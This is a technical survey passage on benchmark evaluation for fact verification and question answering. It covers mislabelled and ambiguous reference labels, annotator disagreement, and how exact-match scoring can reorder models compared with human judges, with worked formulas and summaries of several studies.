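3. Two members of the team read each of these pairs and answered two questions: whether the model's reasoning was correct, and whether anything in it was debatable.

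The team counted a pair as mislabelled if both readers found the reasoning correct and nothing debatable. This applied to 117 pairs, or 6.7% of the whole collection. The model was clearly wrong in 68 cases, and the remaining 159 pairs (9.1%) were ambiguous. The readers agreed on only 52.4% of the pairs at first, so the team rechecked the disagreements to rule out slips.

As Seo and colleagues warn, these percentages don't carry over to the original benchmarks. A classifier had already discarded about 42% of the statements as too vague or subjective to verify, which must have removed many ambiguous ones. Nobody read the other 1,405 pairs, so a wrong label there would have gone unnoticed if all four models had made the same mistake as the annotator.

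The team sorted the ambiguous pairs into four main kinds, with 2.5% left over.

| Kind of ambiguity | Share | What the document contains | What the statement adds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Contextual | 37.7% | A profile of a fashion photographer called Richardson | His first name is Terry |
| Linguistic | 29.6% | A bookmaker's comment on its offensive tweet: "It was a joke, and no offense was meant" | The bookmaker apologised |
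| Knowledge | 20.1% | A table of a language's sounds, including the phonetic symbol ɲ | The language has the Spanish ñ |
| Numerical | 10.1% | An average weight of 197.9 pounds | The average is "around 198 pounds" |

Better instructions would settle some of these cases. A rule on rounding would settle the one about the weight, and a rule on background knowledge would settle the one about the ñ. The case about the apology is harder because people disagree about what counts as an apology.

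### How the rankings changed

Seo and colleagues corrected the 117 labels, removed the 159 ambiguous pairs and compared the scores of nine models that were not used in the search. The table shows macro-F1 for the five models that scored highest before these changes.

| Model | Original set | Cleaned set | Ambiguous pairs only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 76.0 (1st) | 86.0 (1st) | 26.7 |
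| MiniCheck | 73.4 (2nd) | 81.2 (5th) | 30.9 |
| o1 | 72.7 (3rd) | 85.4 (2nd) | 9.4 |
| R1-Qwen2.5 32B | 70.8 (4th) | 82.9 (3rd) | 8.7 |
| R1-Llama3.3 70B | 69.7 (5th) | 81.7 (4th) | 11.1 |

MiniCheck, a small model trained for fact verification, scored 0.7 points higher than o1 on the original set but 4.2 points lower on the cleaned one. Anyone choosing between them based on the original scores would probably have picked the weaker model.

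Some of this change may come from how the team searched, though. The readers saw only pairs on which a general-purpose model's answer differed from the label. Ambiguous pairs on which all four models' answers matched the label stayed in the benchmark. The cleaning therefore favours models that tend to answer as those four do, and o1 is closely related to o3-mini.

The scores on the ambiguous pairs also suggest a selection effect. o1 scored 9.4, far below what a coin toss would score, so it must have contradicted nearly all of these labels. Choosing pairs because similar models had contradicted their labels would cause that, though ambiguity alone wouldn't. Seo and colleagues suggest instead that the benchmarks follow different conventions for ambiguous cases, which may also be true. Reading a random sample of the other 1,405 pairs would show how much the selection contributed.

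### Wrong verdicts that may not be wrong

Usmanova, Iklassov and colleagues (2026), in *How Robust Are Automated Fact-Checking Systems?*, studied the same problem by examining errors. They ran nine systems on AVeriTeC, SciFact and two climate benchmarks, Climate-FEVER and ClimateCheck. The systems ranged from a random guesser and simple word-based classifiers to Llama 3.1 and the two best entries in the 2025 AVeriTeC competition.

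They then sampled 40 verdicts that didn't match the reference and had each classified as a genuine model error, an annotation mistake or a debatable case. In one debatable case from SciFact, the claim is that a protein regulates inflammation, and the abstract says it "modulates" inflammation. The reference label is SUPPORTS, but the system answered NEI (not enough information). In an AVeriTeC case classified as an annotation mistake, the label was "conflicting evidence", but the recorded evidence gave only one side.

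Two language models, Claude Opus 4.8 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, classified the errors. Both attributed 38% of them to annotation mistakes or debatable labels. That is about 15 cases, and with a sample this small the true share could plausibly be from 24% to 53%. The two models agreed on only 72% of the cases, and models from one developer may also make the same mistakes. Elsewhere the paper attributes "most" failures to annotation, which the 38% figure doesn't support.

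Systems did especially badly on the "conflicting evidence" label, which AVeriTeC and Climate-FEVER use. Usmanova and colleagues report F1 scores of 0.00 to 0.20 for it, although one classifier reached 0.22. Random guessing scored 0.14 on AVeriTeC, beating six of the ten other set-ups, and 0.13 on Climate-FEVER, where it beat eight. The ten set-ups include Llama twice, with and without retrieved evidence.

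The team suspects that the low scores on AVeriTeC's "Conflicting Evidence/Cherrypicking" label come from the label itself. It covers both evidence that points in opposite directions and claims that cherry-pick the evidence, so annotators may find it hard to apply consistently. But the label is also rare, so the low scores may only mean that systems hardly ever choose it. Separating the two explanations would require measuring how often annotators agree on this label in particular.

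Usmanova and colleagues conclude that label noise could explain accuracy gaps of less than about five points. By that standard, Climate-FEVER has no clear winner, because the top five set-ups scored between 44.1% and 45.2%. One of the five was a word-based classifier that was given no evidence. On SciFact, the leading system scored 70.2% and the next 56.6%, a gap too large to dismiss as label noise.

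A five-point margin is a rule of thumb, and the right margin depends on which systems are being compared. If two systems give the same verdict on a mislabelled claim, the bad label changes both scores equally, so the gap between them stays the same. A researcher comparing two systems with close scores can therefore check only the claims on which their verdicts differ, which is much less work than auditing the whole benchmark.

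### What "human judgement" means when people disagree

Comparing a scorer with human judgement is straightforward only if the humans agree. Kamalloo and colleagues' two judges disagreed on 13.6% of answers, and agreement can be lower on other tasks. In an audit for *Do Factuality Methods Make LLMs More Factual?* (2026), two annotators agreed in 77.8% of 261 cases on whether the evidence supported a claim. A model that matched one of these annotators 78% of the time would be doing about as well as the other annotator.

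Most benchmarks hide such differences by combining several judgements into one label. In *Rethinking the Evaluation of LLM Fact-Checkers*, Niwa, Yamada and colleagues (2026) had three annotators judge each of 1,913 claims from language models' answers to Japanese questions. Under their rule, a judgement of "supported" or "refuted" overrides NEI, and a majority vote settles conflicts between "supported" and "refuted". If two annotators choose NEI and one chooses "refuted", the reference label is therefore "refuted", and a model that answers NEI scores 0. With a simple majority vote, the label would be NEI and the model would score 1.

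The rule exists because an annotator who chooses "supported" or "refuted" has found evidence for that label. This makes sense if the other two annotators overlooked a passage, but less sense if all three read the same passage and only one thought it contradicted the claim.

Whether a label is correct can also depend on the date. Answers to 46% of the questions in this benchmark can change over time, so Niwa and colleagues attach a reference time to each label and give the model that time. Without it, a model could lose points for naming a company's new chief executive if the label predates the change.

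Expertise doesn't guarantee a correct label either. In *DeepFact*, Huang, Ribeiro and colleagues (2026) asked PhD-level specialists to check claims from AI-written research reports in their own fields. The claims included a hidden set whose correct labels the team already knew, and the specialists got only 60.8% of these right. After four rounds of reviewing a model's objections to existing labels, together with the evidence, their accuracy on the hidden set rose to 90.9%.

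Huang and colleagues therefore propose benchmarks with labels that can change. A model that disagrees with a label submits its evidence, and an auditor rules on the label before the model is scored. This has the same weakness as the search through the fourteen benchmarks, because nobody reviews a wrong label that the model agrees with. The hidden claims offer some protection, since their labels don't depend on what any model disputes.

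Greater expertise can't settle a label that experts disagree about. If 60% of experts would choose the majority label on each claim in a long test, an expert picked at random would score about 60% and have almost no chance of scoring 90%. *The Illusion of AI Expertise Under Uncertainty* (2026) argues that such a dataset may not distinguish an expert from someone labelling at random.

One option is to remove the disputed items. *MUCH* (2025), a multilingual benchmark of claims by language models, removed them, and the kappa between its two human annotators rose from 0.797 to 0.922. This makes the scores easier to interpret, but they no longer cover the ambiguous claims that a fact-checker meets in practice.

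### Scoring against the spread of labels

Another proposal is to keep the disagreement and make it the reference. Let p(c) be the share of annotators who chose label c, and q(c) the probability that the model gives it. A simple score is the overlap between the two distributions,

overlap = Σ min(p(c), q(c)), where c runs over the labels.

It is 1 if the distributions are identical and 0 if they have no label in common. *Bridging the Gap* (2025) uses the Jensen–Shannon divergence instead, for which lower is better:

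JSD = ½ Σ p(c) log₂(p(c)/m(c)) + ½ Σ q(c) log₂(q(c)/m(c)), where m(c) is the average of p(c) and q(c).

Suppose ten people judge whether the bookmaker apologised. Six choose SUPPORTS, one REFUTES and three NEI.

| | SUPPORTS | REFUTES | NEI | Exact match | Overlap | JSD |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Annotators | 0.6 | 0.1 | 0.3 | | | |
| Model A | 0.5 | 0.1 | 0.4 | 1 | 0.9 | 0.008 |
| Model B | 1.0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0.6 | 0.236 |
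| Model C | 0.4 | 0.1 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.8 | 0.033 |

For Model C, the overlap is 0.4 + 0.1 + 0.3 = 0.8. Exact match against the majority label ranks C last, but the other two measures rank it above B, which is certain about a claim that people disagree about.

Some evidence suggests that disagreement among annotators is worth measuring. *Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation* (2026) compared 13 language models with human annotators and found that the models disagreed with people, and with each other, mostly on the texts that people also disagreed about. Much of the disagreement therefore seems to come from the texts or the instructions rather than from mistakes particular to one model.

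But a model can match the spread of opinion well and still make a poor decision. *Instance-Level Costs for Nuanced Classifier Evaluation* (2026) makes this objection to such metrics in general. If a website has to act on a single verdict, Model C gives it NEI, which only three of the ten people chose, while Model B gives it the verdict that most people would accept.

The spread of labels also doesn't show why annotators differ. Six may see only an apology in the bookmaker's comment, or all ten may see both readings and have to pick one. *We're Afraid Language Models Aren't Modeling Ambiguity* (2023) found that individual annotators can recognise ambiguity, and that ambiguity explains much of the variation in their labels. Asking each annotator which readings are possible might therefore be more informative than counting forced choices.

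### When disagreement is a mistake

The most damaging objection is that some of the disagreement is just error. Weber-Genzel and colleagues tested this on 500 items from natural language inference, a task much like fact verification. Each item pairs a premise with a statement, which the premise can entail, contradict or leave open ("neutral"). Four annotators labelled every item and gave a reason for each label. At least a month later, they judged all the reasons, including their own, without seeing who had written them.

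In one example, the premise is that newspaper inserts might cost as little as 5 or 6 cents each, and the statement is that they can cost as much as $5. Two annotators chose "neutral" because the premise gives no maximum. One chose "entailment", apparently after reading cents as dollars, and one chose "contradiction". In the second round, the annotators who had chosen "entailment" and "contradiction" each rejected their own reasons, which left only "neutral".

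Before this correction, the reference distribution was 25% entailment, 50% neutral and 25% contradiction. A model certain of "neutral" would have had an overlap of 0.5, and a model that reproduced the annotators' mistakes would have had an overlap of 1. After the correction, the first model's overlap is 1 and the second's is 0.5.

Even here, error is hard to separate from variation, since two of the other annotators still accepted the reason for "contradiction". Weber-Genzel and colleagues count a label as an error only if everyone who gave it rejects their own reasons for it. By this test, 37.6% of the items had at least one wrong label. The share is probably lower in ordinary benchmarks, because the team drew its items from a set on which earlier annotators had disagreed.

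Much of the disagreement remained, however. The average number of different labels per item fell from 1.76 to 1.50, so about two thirds of the excess over a single label was still there. Scoring against a distribution is therefore reasonable if someone has first removed the mistakes, but removing them takes a lot of time. The two rounds took each annotator about 41 hours, or 164 hours in all for 500 items. At that rate, the 19,998 claims in FEVER's test set would take more than 6,500 hours.

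## When exact match puts models in a different order from human judges

Exact match can rank a weaker model above a stronger one even if every reference label is right and the human judges agree. This can happen when exact match scores some models' outputs incorrectly more often than others'. If it lowered every model's score by ten points, the order would stay the same.

### The score equation

Three numbers determine a model's exact-match score. Let a be its human-judged accuracy, m the share of its correct outputs that the scorer rejects, and f the share of its wrong outputs that the scorer accepts. The score is then

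S = a(1 − m) + (1 − a)f,

which is the same as f + a(1 − m − f). If two models have the same m and the same f, subtracting one score from the other gives

gap in score = gap in accuracy × (1 − m − f).

The better model therefore ranks higher as long as m + f is below 1. If m + f is exactly 1, every model gets the same score. Above 1, the ranking reverses because the scorer accepts a larger share of wrong outputs than of correct ones, but only a very bad scorer would do this.

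Equal error rates shrink the gap between two models. With m = 0.15 and f = 0, accuracies of 85% and 80% become scores of 72.25% and 68%, so a 5-point lead shrinks to 4.25 points.

### A worked reversal

Suppose instead that m differs between the two models.

| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Human-judged accuracy (a) | 0.85 | 0.80 |
| Correct outputs rejected (m) | 0.15 | 0.01 |
| Wrong outputs accepted (f) | 0 | 0 |
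| Exact-match score (S) | 0.72 | 0.79 |

Model A is 5 points more accurate but scores 7 points lower. This could happen if A often adds an explanation to its label and B almost never does. When f is 0 for both, B overtakes A if

(1 − m of B) / (1 − m of A) > (a of A) / (a of B).

Here the left side is 1.16 and the right side is 1.06. Model A would have kept its lead only if the scorer had rejected less than about 6.8% of its correct outputs. When the models' accuracies are closer, a smaller difference in rejection rates can reverse their order. For accuracies of 85% and 84%, the order reverses if the scorer rejects 1.2% of the better model's correct outputs and none of the other's.

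False acceptances can also reverse the order. If the scorer makes no mistakes on Model A but accepts 30% of Model B's wrong outputs, B scores 0.80 + 0.20 × 0.30 = 0.86, above A's 0.85. A model could raise its score this way by naming several candidates in each answer, if the scorer only checks whether the reference answer appears somewhere in the text.

### Working back to human-judged accuracy

Solving the score equation for a gives a correction:

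a = (S − f) / (1 − m − f).

For Model A this is 0.7225/0.85 = 0.85. Epidemiologists use the same formula to estimate how common a disease is from an imperfect test.

The correction needs a sample of human judgements for each model, on the same benchmark and with the same prompt. Using another model's m would ignore the differences between models that the correction is meant to account for. If people judge 200 random outputs from Model A, about 170 will be correct, which is enough to estimate m to within about 5 percentage points. The estimate of f will be much less certain because only about 30 outputs will be wrong. Even if the scorer accepted none of those 30, the true f could be as high as 10%.

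It is usually cheaper to sample the zeros and the ones separately. If people judge that a share u of the zeros and a share v of the ones are correct, then

a = S · v + (1 − S) · u.

With a fixed label set and reliable reference labels, v should be close to 1, so the judges can spend most of their time on the answers that exact match scored zero. About 46% of Model A's zeros are actually correct, and judging 100 of them would estimate its accuracy to within about 2.7 points. About 4% of Model B's zeros are correct, and judging 100 of them would estimate its accuracy to within 0.8 points. On a large benchmark, these 200 judgements would therefore be enough to show that A is better.

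It is easy to confuse u with m. For Model A, u is 46% because it is a share of the zeros, while m is 15% because it is a share of the correct outputs. Using u instead of m in the first formula would give Model A an accuracy of 134%.

### What a test of 300 claims can show

Chance can also reverse a ranking. If a model scores S on n randomly chosen claims, the 95% margin of error is about

1.96 · √(S(1 − S)/n).

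SciFact's development set has 300 claims, so a score of 80% on it has a margin of error of about 4.5 points either way.

When two models judge the same claims, the margin of error on the difference in their accuracy depends on how often exactly one of them is right. If that happens on a share q of n claims and the difference is d, the 95% margin is about 1.96 · √((q − d²)/n). Suppose people judge every output on 300 claims and Model A leads Model B by 5 points. If exactly one model is right on 15% of the claims, the margin is 4.3 points. If the models' errors are unrelated, that share is 29% and the margin is 6.1 points, so 300 claims are too few to detect A's lead reliably.

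A larger test reduces this uncertainty, but it doesn't stop exact match from rejecting more of one model's correct answers than the other's. Model B leads by 7 points under exact match. If the two models' errors are unrelated, the margin of error on that lead is 6.8 points with 300 claims and 2.2 points with 3,000, so the larger test only makes the wrong ranking look more certain.

### Five systems and two sets of questions

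The results of an early comparison with human judges closely fit the score equation. In *Evaluating Open-QA Evaluation*, Wang, Cheng and colleagues (2023) ran five systems on 3,020 questions from Natural Questions, which come from Google searches, and 1,938 from TriviaQA, which come from trivia websites. They judged every answer by hand and published the results as the EVOUNA dataset.

The table shows accuracy in percent according to the human judges and according to string matching, as well as m, which follows from the recall the paper reports for string matching.

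| System | Natural Questions: humans | Strings | m | TriviaQA: humans | Strings | m |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bing Chat | 79.9 | 65.4 | 20.2 | 89.6 | 81.6 | 10.1 |
| ChatGPT-4 | 78.8 | 61.8 | 21.9 | 90.2 | 82.1 | 9.4 |
| ChatGPT-3.5 | 73.0 | 57.9 | 23.8 | 84.5 | 76.7 | 9.2 |
| FiD | 68.9 | 59.2 | 14.6 | 81.5 | 73.5 | 10.0 |
| GPT-3.5 | 65.5 | 50.7 | 22.9 | 78.4 | 71.0 | 9.7 |

On TriviaQA, m is between 9% and 10% for all five systems, and string matching ranks them in the same order as the human judges. On Natural Questions, m is much lower for FiD, an older system trained to give short answers, than for the chat models. String matching ranks FiD above ChatGPT-3.5 on this dataset, while the human judges rank it below. The rest of the order is the same.

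Wang and colleagues write that the two rankings "diverge significantly", which is too strong for one swap between neighbours on one of two datasets. Even that swap is more of a tie than a reversal. ChatGPT-3.5's human-judged lead of 4.1 points is too large to put down to chance on 3,020 questions, but FiD's lead of 1.3 points under string matching is not. (Another table in the paper prints different human scores for the same systems. The published precision and recall fit the scores used here.)

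The comparison also favored the chat models. The team scored FiD by exact match but gave the others credit if a reference answer appeared anywhere in their response, because their responses were too long to match exactly. FiD would almost certainly have come first if the team had scored all five by exact match.

### How much a rank correlation can hide

A rank correlation condenses such a comparison into one number. Kendall's tau, which Kamalloo and colleagues' results gave as 0.23 for exact match, counts pairs of systems. Spearman's coefficient uses the distance each system moves. For K models without ties,

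ρ = 1 − 6 · Σd² / (K(K² − 1)),

where d is the difference between a model's positions in the two rankings. On Natural Questions, FiD and ChatGPT-3.5 each move one place, so Σd² is 2 and ρ is 1 − 12/120 = 0.9. Kendall's tau for the same swap is 0.8, because nine of the ten pairs keep their order and one doesn't. The two coefficients therefore can't be compared directly.

When many models are compared, a high rank correlation can hide a serious error about one of them. Suppose one of 36 models falls 18 places and the 18 models below it each move up one. Then Σd² is 18² + 18 = 342, and ρ is still 0.96. That might satisfy a researcher checking whether a benchmark works in general, but the ranking would badly mislead someone considering the model that fell.

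### Thirty-six models and one required phrase

A fall of this size occurred in *BERT-as-a-Judge*, a study by Gisserot-Boukhlef, Boizard and colleagues (2026). They ran 36 open models, with 135 million to 70 billion parameters, on 15 tasks. They prompted each model to end its reply with "Final answer:" followed by the answer. A search pattern extracted the text after that phrase, and a rule compared it with the reference.

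The team used exact match only for the six multiple-choice tasks. For answers taken from a passage, they used ROUGE-L, which measures overlapping word sequences, and for mathematics they used Math-Verify, a program that tests whether two expressions are equal.

The table compares the multiple-choice results under exact match with a language model's judgements of the same replies. It divides each change in accuracy, in percentage points, into the part due to replies from which the pattern extracted nothing and the part due to replies whose extracted answer failed the comparison. The changes in rank are averages over the six tasks.

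| Model | Change in accuracy | From parsing | From matching | Change in rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-3 4B | +0.3 | −0.2 | +0.5 | up 6.2 |
| Qwen-3 4B | −3.2 | −0.5 | −2.7 | up 3.5 |
| Qwen-3 14B | −19.3 | −0.7 | −18.6 | down 13.2 |
| Llama-3 8B | −23.3 | −0.9 | −22.3 | down 6.4 |
| Qwen-3 32B | −23.8 | −0.5 | −23.3 | down 17.6 |

Qwen-3 32B fell about 18 places although it nearly always wrote the required phrase. The problem was in the text after the phrase, which presumably included something besides the letter. For example, the scorer would extract "B) gravity" from "Final answer: B) gravity", and that doesn't equal "B". A low rate of parsing failures therefore doesn't show that a scorer is extracting a model's answers correctly.

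Gemma-3 4B rose six places with almost no change in its accuracy, because other models dropped below it. In the Qwen-3 family, the loss in accuracy grew with model size from 4B upwards, so exact match understated the benefit of a larger model. The error also varied by task. Qwen-3 32B fell 26 places on GPQA, a set of hard science questions, but only one on TruthfulQA, which tests common misconceptions.

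The results on MATH, a set of competition problems, show that large scoring errors can affect rankings less when they are similar across models. The seven Gemma-3 and Qwen-3 models with at least 4 billion parameters each lost between 27 and 30 points, yet none moved more than four places. Llama-3 70B lost 73 points and fell 16 places. The pattern used to extract answers found none in 92% of that model's replies.

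For all these comparisons, Gisserot-Boukhlef and colleagues used a large language model, Nemotron-Super-v1.5, to label answers as correct or incorrect. Eleven people checked its labels with 3,212 annotations and agreed with them 97.5% of the time. In about a fifth of the 80 disagreements, the human had misread something.

If Nemotron misjudged 2.5% of correct outputs and 2.5% of wrong ones for every model, the score equation would give 0.025 + 0.95a, which shrinks each gap by 5% and preserves the order. The paper reports agreement by task, not by model, so Nemotron may have scored some models more leniently than others. That could move models with similar scores by a place or two, but it would hardly explain Qwen-3 32B's loss of 24 points.

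### Rankings that change with the prompt

If m depends on how a model phrases its answers, rewording the prompt can change m and reorder the models. Hua, Tang and colleagues tested this in *Flaw or Artifact?* (2025) with seven models, six benchmarks and twelve prompt templates per benchmark. The templates differed in wording and in details such as whether the options were labelled with letters or numbers. For each pair of templates, they computed Spearman's coefficient between the two rankings of the models, then averaged the coefficients over all pairs.

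| Benchmark | Models compared | Rigid scoring | LLM judge |
|---|---|---|---|
| ARC-Challenge (school science) | 4 | 0.30 | 0.92 |
| OpenbookQA (school science) | 4 | 0.42 | 0.74 |
| GPQA Diamond (graduate science) | 4 | 0.15 | 0.50 |
| MATH | 7 | 0.96 | 0.96 |

On ARC-Challenge, the ranking of the four open models depended heavily on the template under rigid scoring, but hardly at all when the judge scored the answers. Under rigid scoring, the accuracy of one of the models, Gemma-2, ranged from 25% to 90% across templates.

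The paper also reports the judge's coefficients with three commercial models added, which raises the GPQA coefficient from 0.50 to 0.90. The added models are probably so much better than the other four that no template could rank them lower, so only the four-model coefficients allow a fair comparison with rigid scoring.

These results are only indirect evidence about exact match. On the multiple-choice benchmarks, rigid scoring picked the option the model gave the highest probability, without comparing any strings. The coefficients also measure whether a ranking is stable, which doesn't show whether people would agree with it.

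Hua and colleagues had human annotators judge Gemma-2's answers to 50 ARC-Challenge questions under all twelve templates. For 86% of the questions, the answers were either all correct or all wrong, which supports the view that the wide swings in Gemma-2's score came mostly from the scoring. On GPQA, this was true of only 52% of the questions, so the prompt often changed whether the model was right.

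The main evidence for fixed rules comes from MATH. The MATH scoring program simplifies expressions and checks whether they are mathematically equivalent, and its rankings were as stable as the judge's. Careful rules can evidently handle changes of wording when a program can analyse the form of the answers. But stable rankings can still be wrong, since a rule that rejected every answer from one model would rank that model last under all twelve templates.

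### A reversal on MATH

A reversal much like the one between Models A and B has also occurred on MATH. Yang and Hou (2026), in *Accuracy Hides How Language Models Fail*, gave 150 MATH problems to two DeepSeek models and three Qwen models, with a limit of 2,048 tokens per reply. Under fixed scoring rules, DeepSeek was 7.89 points behind Qwen. A panel of three language models then re-judged answers that the rules had marked wrong. When these answers were counted as correct only if all three accepted them, DeepSeek was 6.89 points ahead.

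The paper's counts make it possible to work out the accuracies and the values of m behind these gaps.

| | Fixed rules | After re-judging | Implied m |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | 75.0% | 92.7% | 19% |
| Qwen | 82.9% | 85.8% | 3% |

Yang and Hou warn that the panel did not check the two families equally. It saw 70 of DeepSeek's 75 failures but only 24 of Qwen's 77. Of the 53 Qwen failures it didn't see, 49 had hit the token limit before giving a final answer, so only the other four might have been correct. Crediting all four would cut DeepSeek's lead to 6.0 points. Unequal checking therefore doesn't explain the reversal if unfinished replies count as wrong. With a higher limit, Qwen might have finished more answers and caught up.

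A larger weakness is that no person judged the answers. The panel of three language models judged all 100 control answers correctly, but the models can still make the same mistakes. They also re-judged only answers that the rules had rejected, so any wrong answers the rules accepted still count as correct in both scores.

### How far this applies to three-label verification

EVOUNA probably overstates the risk of misordering models in fact verification, because a verdict has far fewer acceptable wordings than an open answer. Multiple choice is a closer comparison, since the model also picks from a short list. In *Disentangling Question, Response, and Verifier Languages in Multilingual P(True) Self-Evaluation*, exact match on the option letter agreed with human reviewers about whether the model had chosen the right option in 98.1% of responses. Evidently, m and f can both be small when the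 parser is good and the list of answers is closed.

Agreement fell to 85.6% when the reviewers judged the whole response, mainly because they marked a right option with a wrong justification as incorrect. A fact-checker's readers might likewise reject a correct REFUTES verdict based on a misreading of the evidence. Under that standard, f is no longer close to 0, and a model that guesses well but explains badly will rank higher under exact match than with human judges. Researchers therefore have to decide whether people will judge only the verdict or the whole response before comparing the two rankings.

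If only the verdict counts, a closed label set allows a check that needs no human judges. Suppose the parser never misreads a valid label and the reference labels are right. A correct verdict can then lose its point only if the output is invalid, so human-judged accuracy lies between two known values:

S ≤ a ≤ S + i,

where i is the share of all outputs that are invalid and S counts them as wrong. If two models' ranges don't overlap, format failures can't have reversed their order.

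Aarnes and Setty (2026), in *Towards Robust Numerical Claim Verification*, report enough detail for readers to apply this check. They tested whether models detect altered numbers in a claim, such as an unemployment rate of "six percent" where the evidence gives 3.5%. They compared Qwen3-8B as released with a version they had trained on altered claims. Both had to give a verdict of True or False in a fixed machine-readable format.

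On numerical claims from AVeriTeC, the original model was right in 95.3% of its readable verdicts and the trained model in 93.2%. But the original model gave no readable verdict in 281 of 750 cases, while the trained model always gave one. If unreadable outputs count as wrong, the original model's accuracy drops to about 60%, below the trained model's.

Nobody judged the unreadable outputs, so the original model's accuracy could be anywhere from about 60% to 97%. The trained model's 93.2% falls inside that range, so either model could be more accurate. Even when Aarnes and Setty compared the readable verdicts of the two models on the same cases, the original's lead was not statistically significant. So they describe the benefit of training on AVeriTeC as more readable verdicts rather than better judgement.

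The same check clearly shows that the trained model was more accurate on their Spanish data. On 717 claims made false by altering a number, the original model gave only 175 readable verdicts, of which about 129 were right. Even if all 542 unreadable outputs had contained the right verdict, its accuracy would have been 93.6%, below the trained model's 97.1%.

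## What can replace or repair exact match, and what each option gets wrong

Either model in the AVeriTeC comparison above could have been more accurate, because nobody had read the outputs that the parser rejected. A researcher can deal with such outputs by widening the rules for what counts as a label, changing how the model gives its answer, or having another model compare the output with the reference answer. Moving away from string equality gives credit to more correct outputs, but it also creates new ways for wrong outputs to be marked correct.

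### Synonym lists and search patterns

The repair that takes the least work is a list that maps other wordings to the permitted labels. The researcher writes it before seeing any test outputs, then normalises each output and looks up the whole string in the list. If the prompt tells the model to judge the claim only by the evidence, a list for FEVER might look like this.

| Output after normalisation | Read as | Reason |
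|---|---|---|
| supported, confirmed, true | SUPPORTS | Fits only claims that the evidence supports |
| refuted, contradicted, false | REFUTES | Fits only claims that the evidence contradicts |
| insufficient evidence, cannot tell | NOT ENOUGH INFO | Fits only claims that the evidence leaves open |
| not supported | No label | Could mean REFUTES or NOT ENOUGH INFO |
| partly true, mixed | No label | FEVER has no such verdict |

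The lookup has to match the whole string, or it would misread "cannot be confirmed" just as the substring parser misread "not supported". The list takes almost no compute, and anyone can check it. It typically errs by rejecting a wording that nobody thought to include. It also rejects a label followed by an explanation, a form that made up about two thirds of Llama's invalid replies in Chen and Li's label format on FEVER. It is fine to add wordings after reading development outputs, but not after seeing the test scores, because the researcher could then pick the ones that favour a particular model.

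Search patterns can find a label inside a longer reply, but they have to suit the task. Jo and colleagues tried several on GSM8K, where the answers are numbers. Qwen3-32B scored 3.3% with a strict pattern from LM Eval Harness, 33.3% with a more flexible one from the same program, and 89.6% with a pattern the team adapted to mathematical notation. A score of 3.3% is too low to be believed, but a pattern that lowered the score by only five points would be much harder to notice.

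### Asking the model for its answer again

Answer Regeneration, in which a model rereads its own reasoning and restates its answer, avoids most of this tuning. On MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU with more answer options, it scored 0.3 to 8.1 points higher than the best extraction pattern for all five of Jo and colleagues' models. On GSM8K, it scored higher for four of the five. When the two methods disagreed on GSM8K, people judged the regenerated answer right in 16.3% of cases and the extracted one right in 6.1%, so neither was right in most of them.

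Having a model restate the answer requires a second call, with a long input but a very short output. A small model can do this. When Qwen3-0.6B restated Qwen3-32B's answers on MMLU, the score was 86.3%, compared with 87.1% when the large model restated its own.

The second model must mostly have been reading the answer rather than working it out, because a model with 0.6 billion parameters could hardly have reached 86% from its own knowledge. With the same small model, DeepSeek's Llama-based model scored 68.9%, almost exactly what it scored by restating its own answers. The small model didn't add the extra points that the stronger Qwen3-8B had. If a researcher uses a separate model for this step, a weak one may be safer, because it is less able to repair faulty reasoning.

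### Restricting the output to the label set

Constrained decoding makes invalid outputs impossible. Before each token, the program rules out every token that can't continue a permitted label, rescales the probabilities of the rest and chooses from those. Once the model has written "NOT", for example, it can only complete "NOT ENOUGH INFO". This costs almost nothing, and may even save money by keeping outputs short. But a reply that would have been confused or unfinished now looks like a clear verdict. Like any method that rescales probabilities, constrained decoding may also choose a label the model was very unlikely to write.

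Whether the constraint lowers accuracy depends mainly on when it starts. Jo and colleagues' MMLU results can be used to compare two conditions, and in both the scorer picks among the option letters by probability. The model has to answer at once in the first column and reasons first in the second.

| Model | Letter at once | Reasoning, then letter |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-32B | 78.4 | 87.1 |
| Qwen3-14B | 75.7 | 85.0 |
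| Qwen3-8B | 72.2 | 83.3 |
| DeepSeek-R1, Llama 8B | 53.0 | 68.8 |
| DeepSeek-R1, Qwen3 8B | 66.2 | 80.7 |

These models score 9 to 16 points lower when they answer at once. The missing reasoning must be the cause, since both columns restrict answers to a few letters. Developers trained these models to reason before answering, so other models may lose less.

Balamurali and Cheng (2025), in *Revisiting NLI*, report a more extreme case. They asked two models to judge whether answers matched a reference, and allowed each to reply with only 1 or 0. GPT-4o's verdicts had a correlation of 0.64 with human ones, while Llama-3.1-8B's were almost uncorrelated with them (0.004). Balamurali and Cheng attribute this to the lack of room for reasoning, which is plausible, but they didn't run Llama without the constraint, so the prompt could also be the cause.

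For fact verification, this suggests letting the model reason freely and constraining only the final line. Running a hundred claims without the constraint would show how often the unconstrained label differs from the constrained one.

### A small model trained to compare answers

Some scorers replace string equality with a learned comparison. Gisserot-Boukhlef and colleagues trained a 210-million-parameter encoder, a network that classifies text but doesn't generate it. It takes a question, a model's output and the reference answer, and returns the probability that the output is correct. They trained it on about a million such triplets from seven of their fifteen tasks, using Nemotron's judgements as labels.

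The table shows how often three scorers agreed with Nemotron on test questions, in percent.

| Task | Pattern and rule | Encoder | Qwen-3 14B as judge |
|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU | 88.1 | 98.5 | 98.6 |
| SQuAD-v2 | 72.3 | 89.3 | 81.1 |
| MATH | 73.3 | 93.7 | 93.6 |
| TruthfulQA (not in training) | 92.5 | 98.6 | 98.9 |
| DROP (not in training) | 77.0 | 88.2 | 89.5 |
| AIME 2025 (not in training) | 91.6 | 92.5 | 93.5 |

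The encoder matches a judge nearly seventy times its size on most of these tasks. The SQuAD-v2 result is less clear than it looks, because the 72.3% is the accuracy of a rule based on ROUGE-L, a word-overlap measure, rather than of exact match. The encoder also learned from Nemotron, the model that supplied the test labels, so it may have picked up Nemotron's tendencies along with its good judgements, an advantage that Qwen-3 didn't have.

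The encoder scores 89.3% on SQuAD-v2, so it misjudges about one answer in nine. It does best when the reference answer is a letter and worst when it is a phrase from a passage. Its accuracy also depends on the style of the answers it was trained on. An encoder trained on answers with a fixed final line scored 84.3% on free-form answers from passages, compared with 91.6% for one trained on free-form answers.

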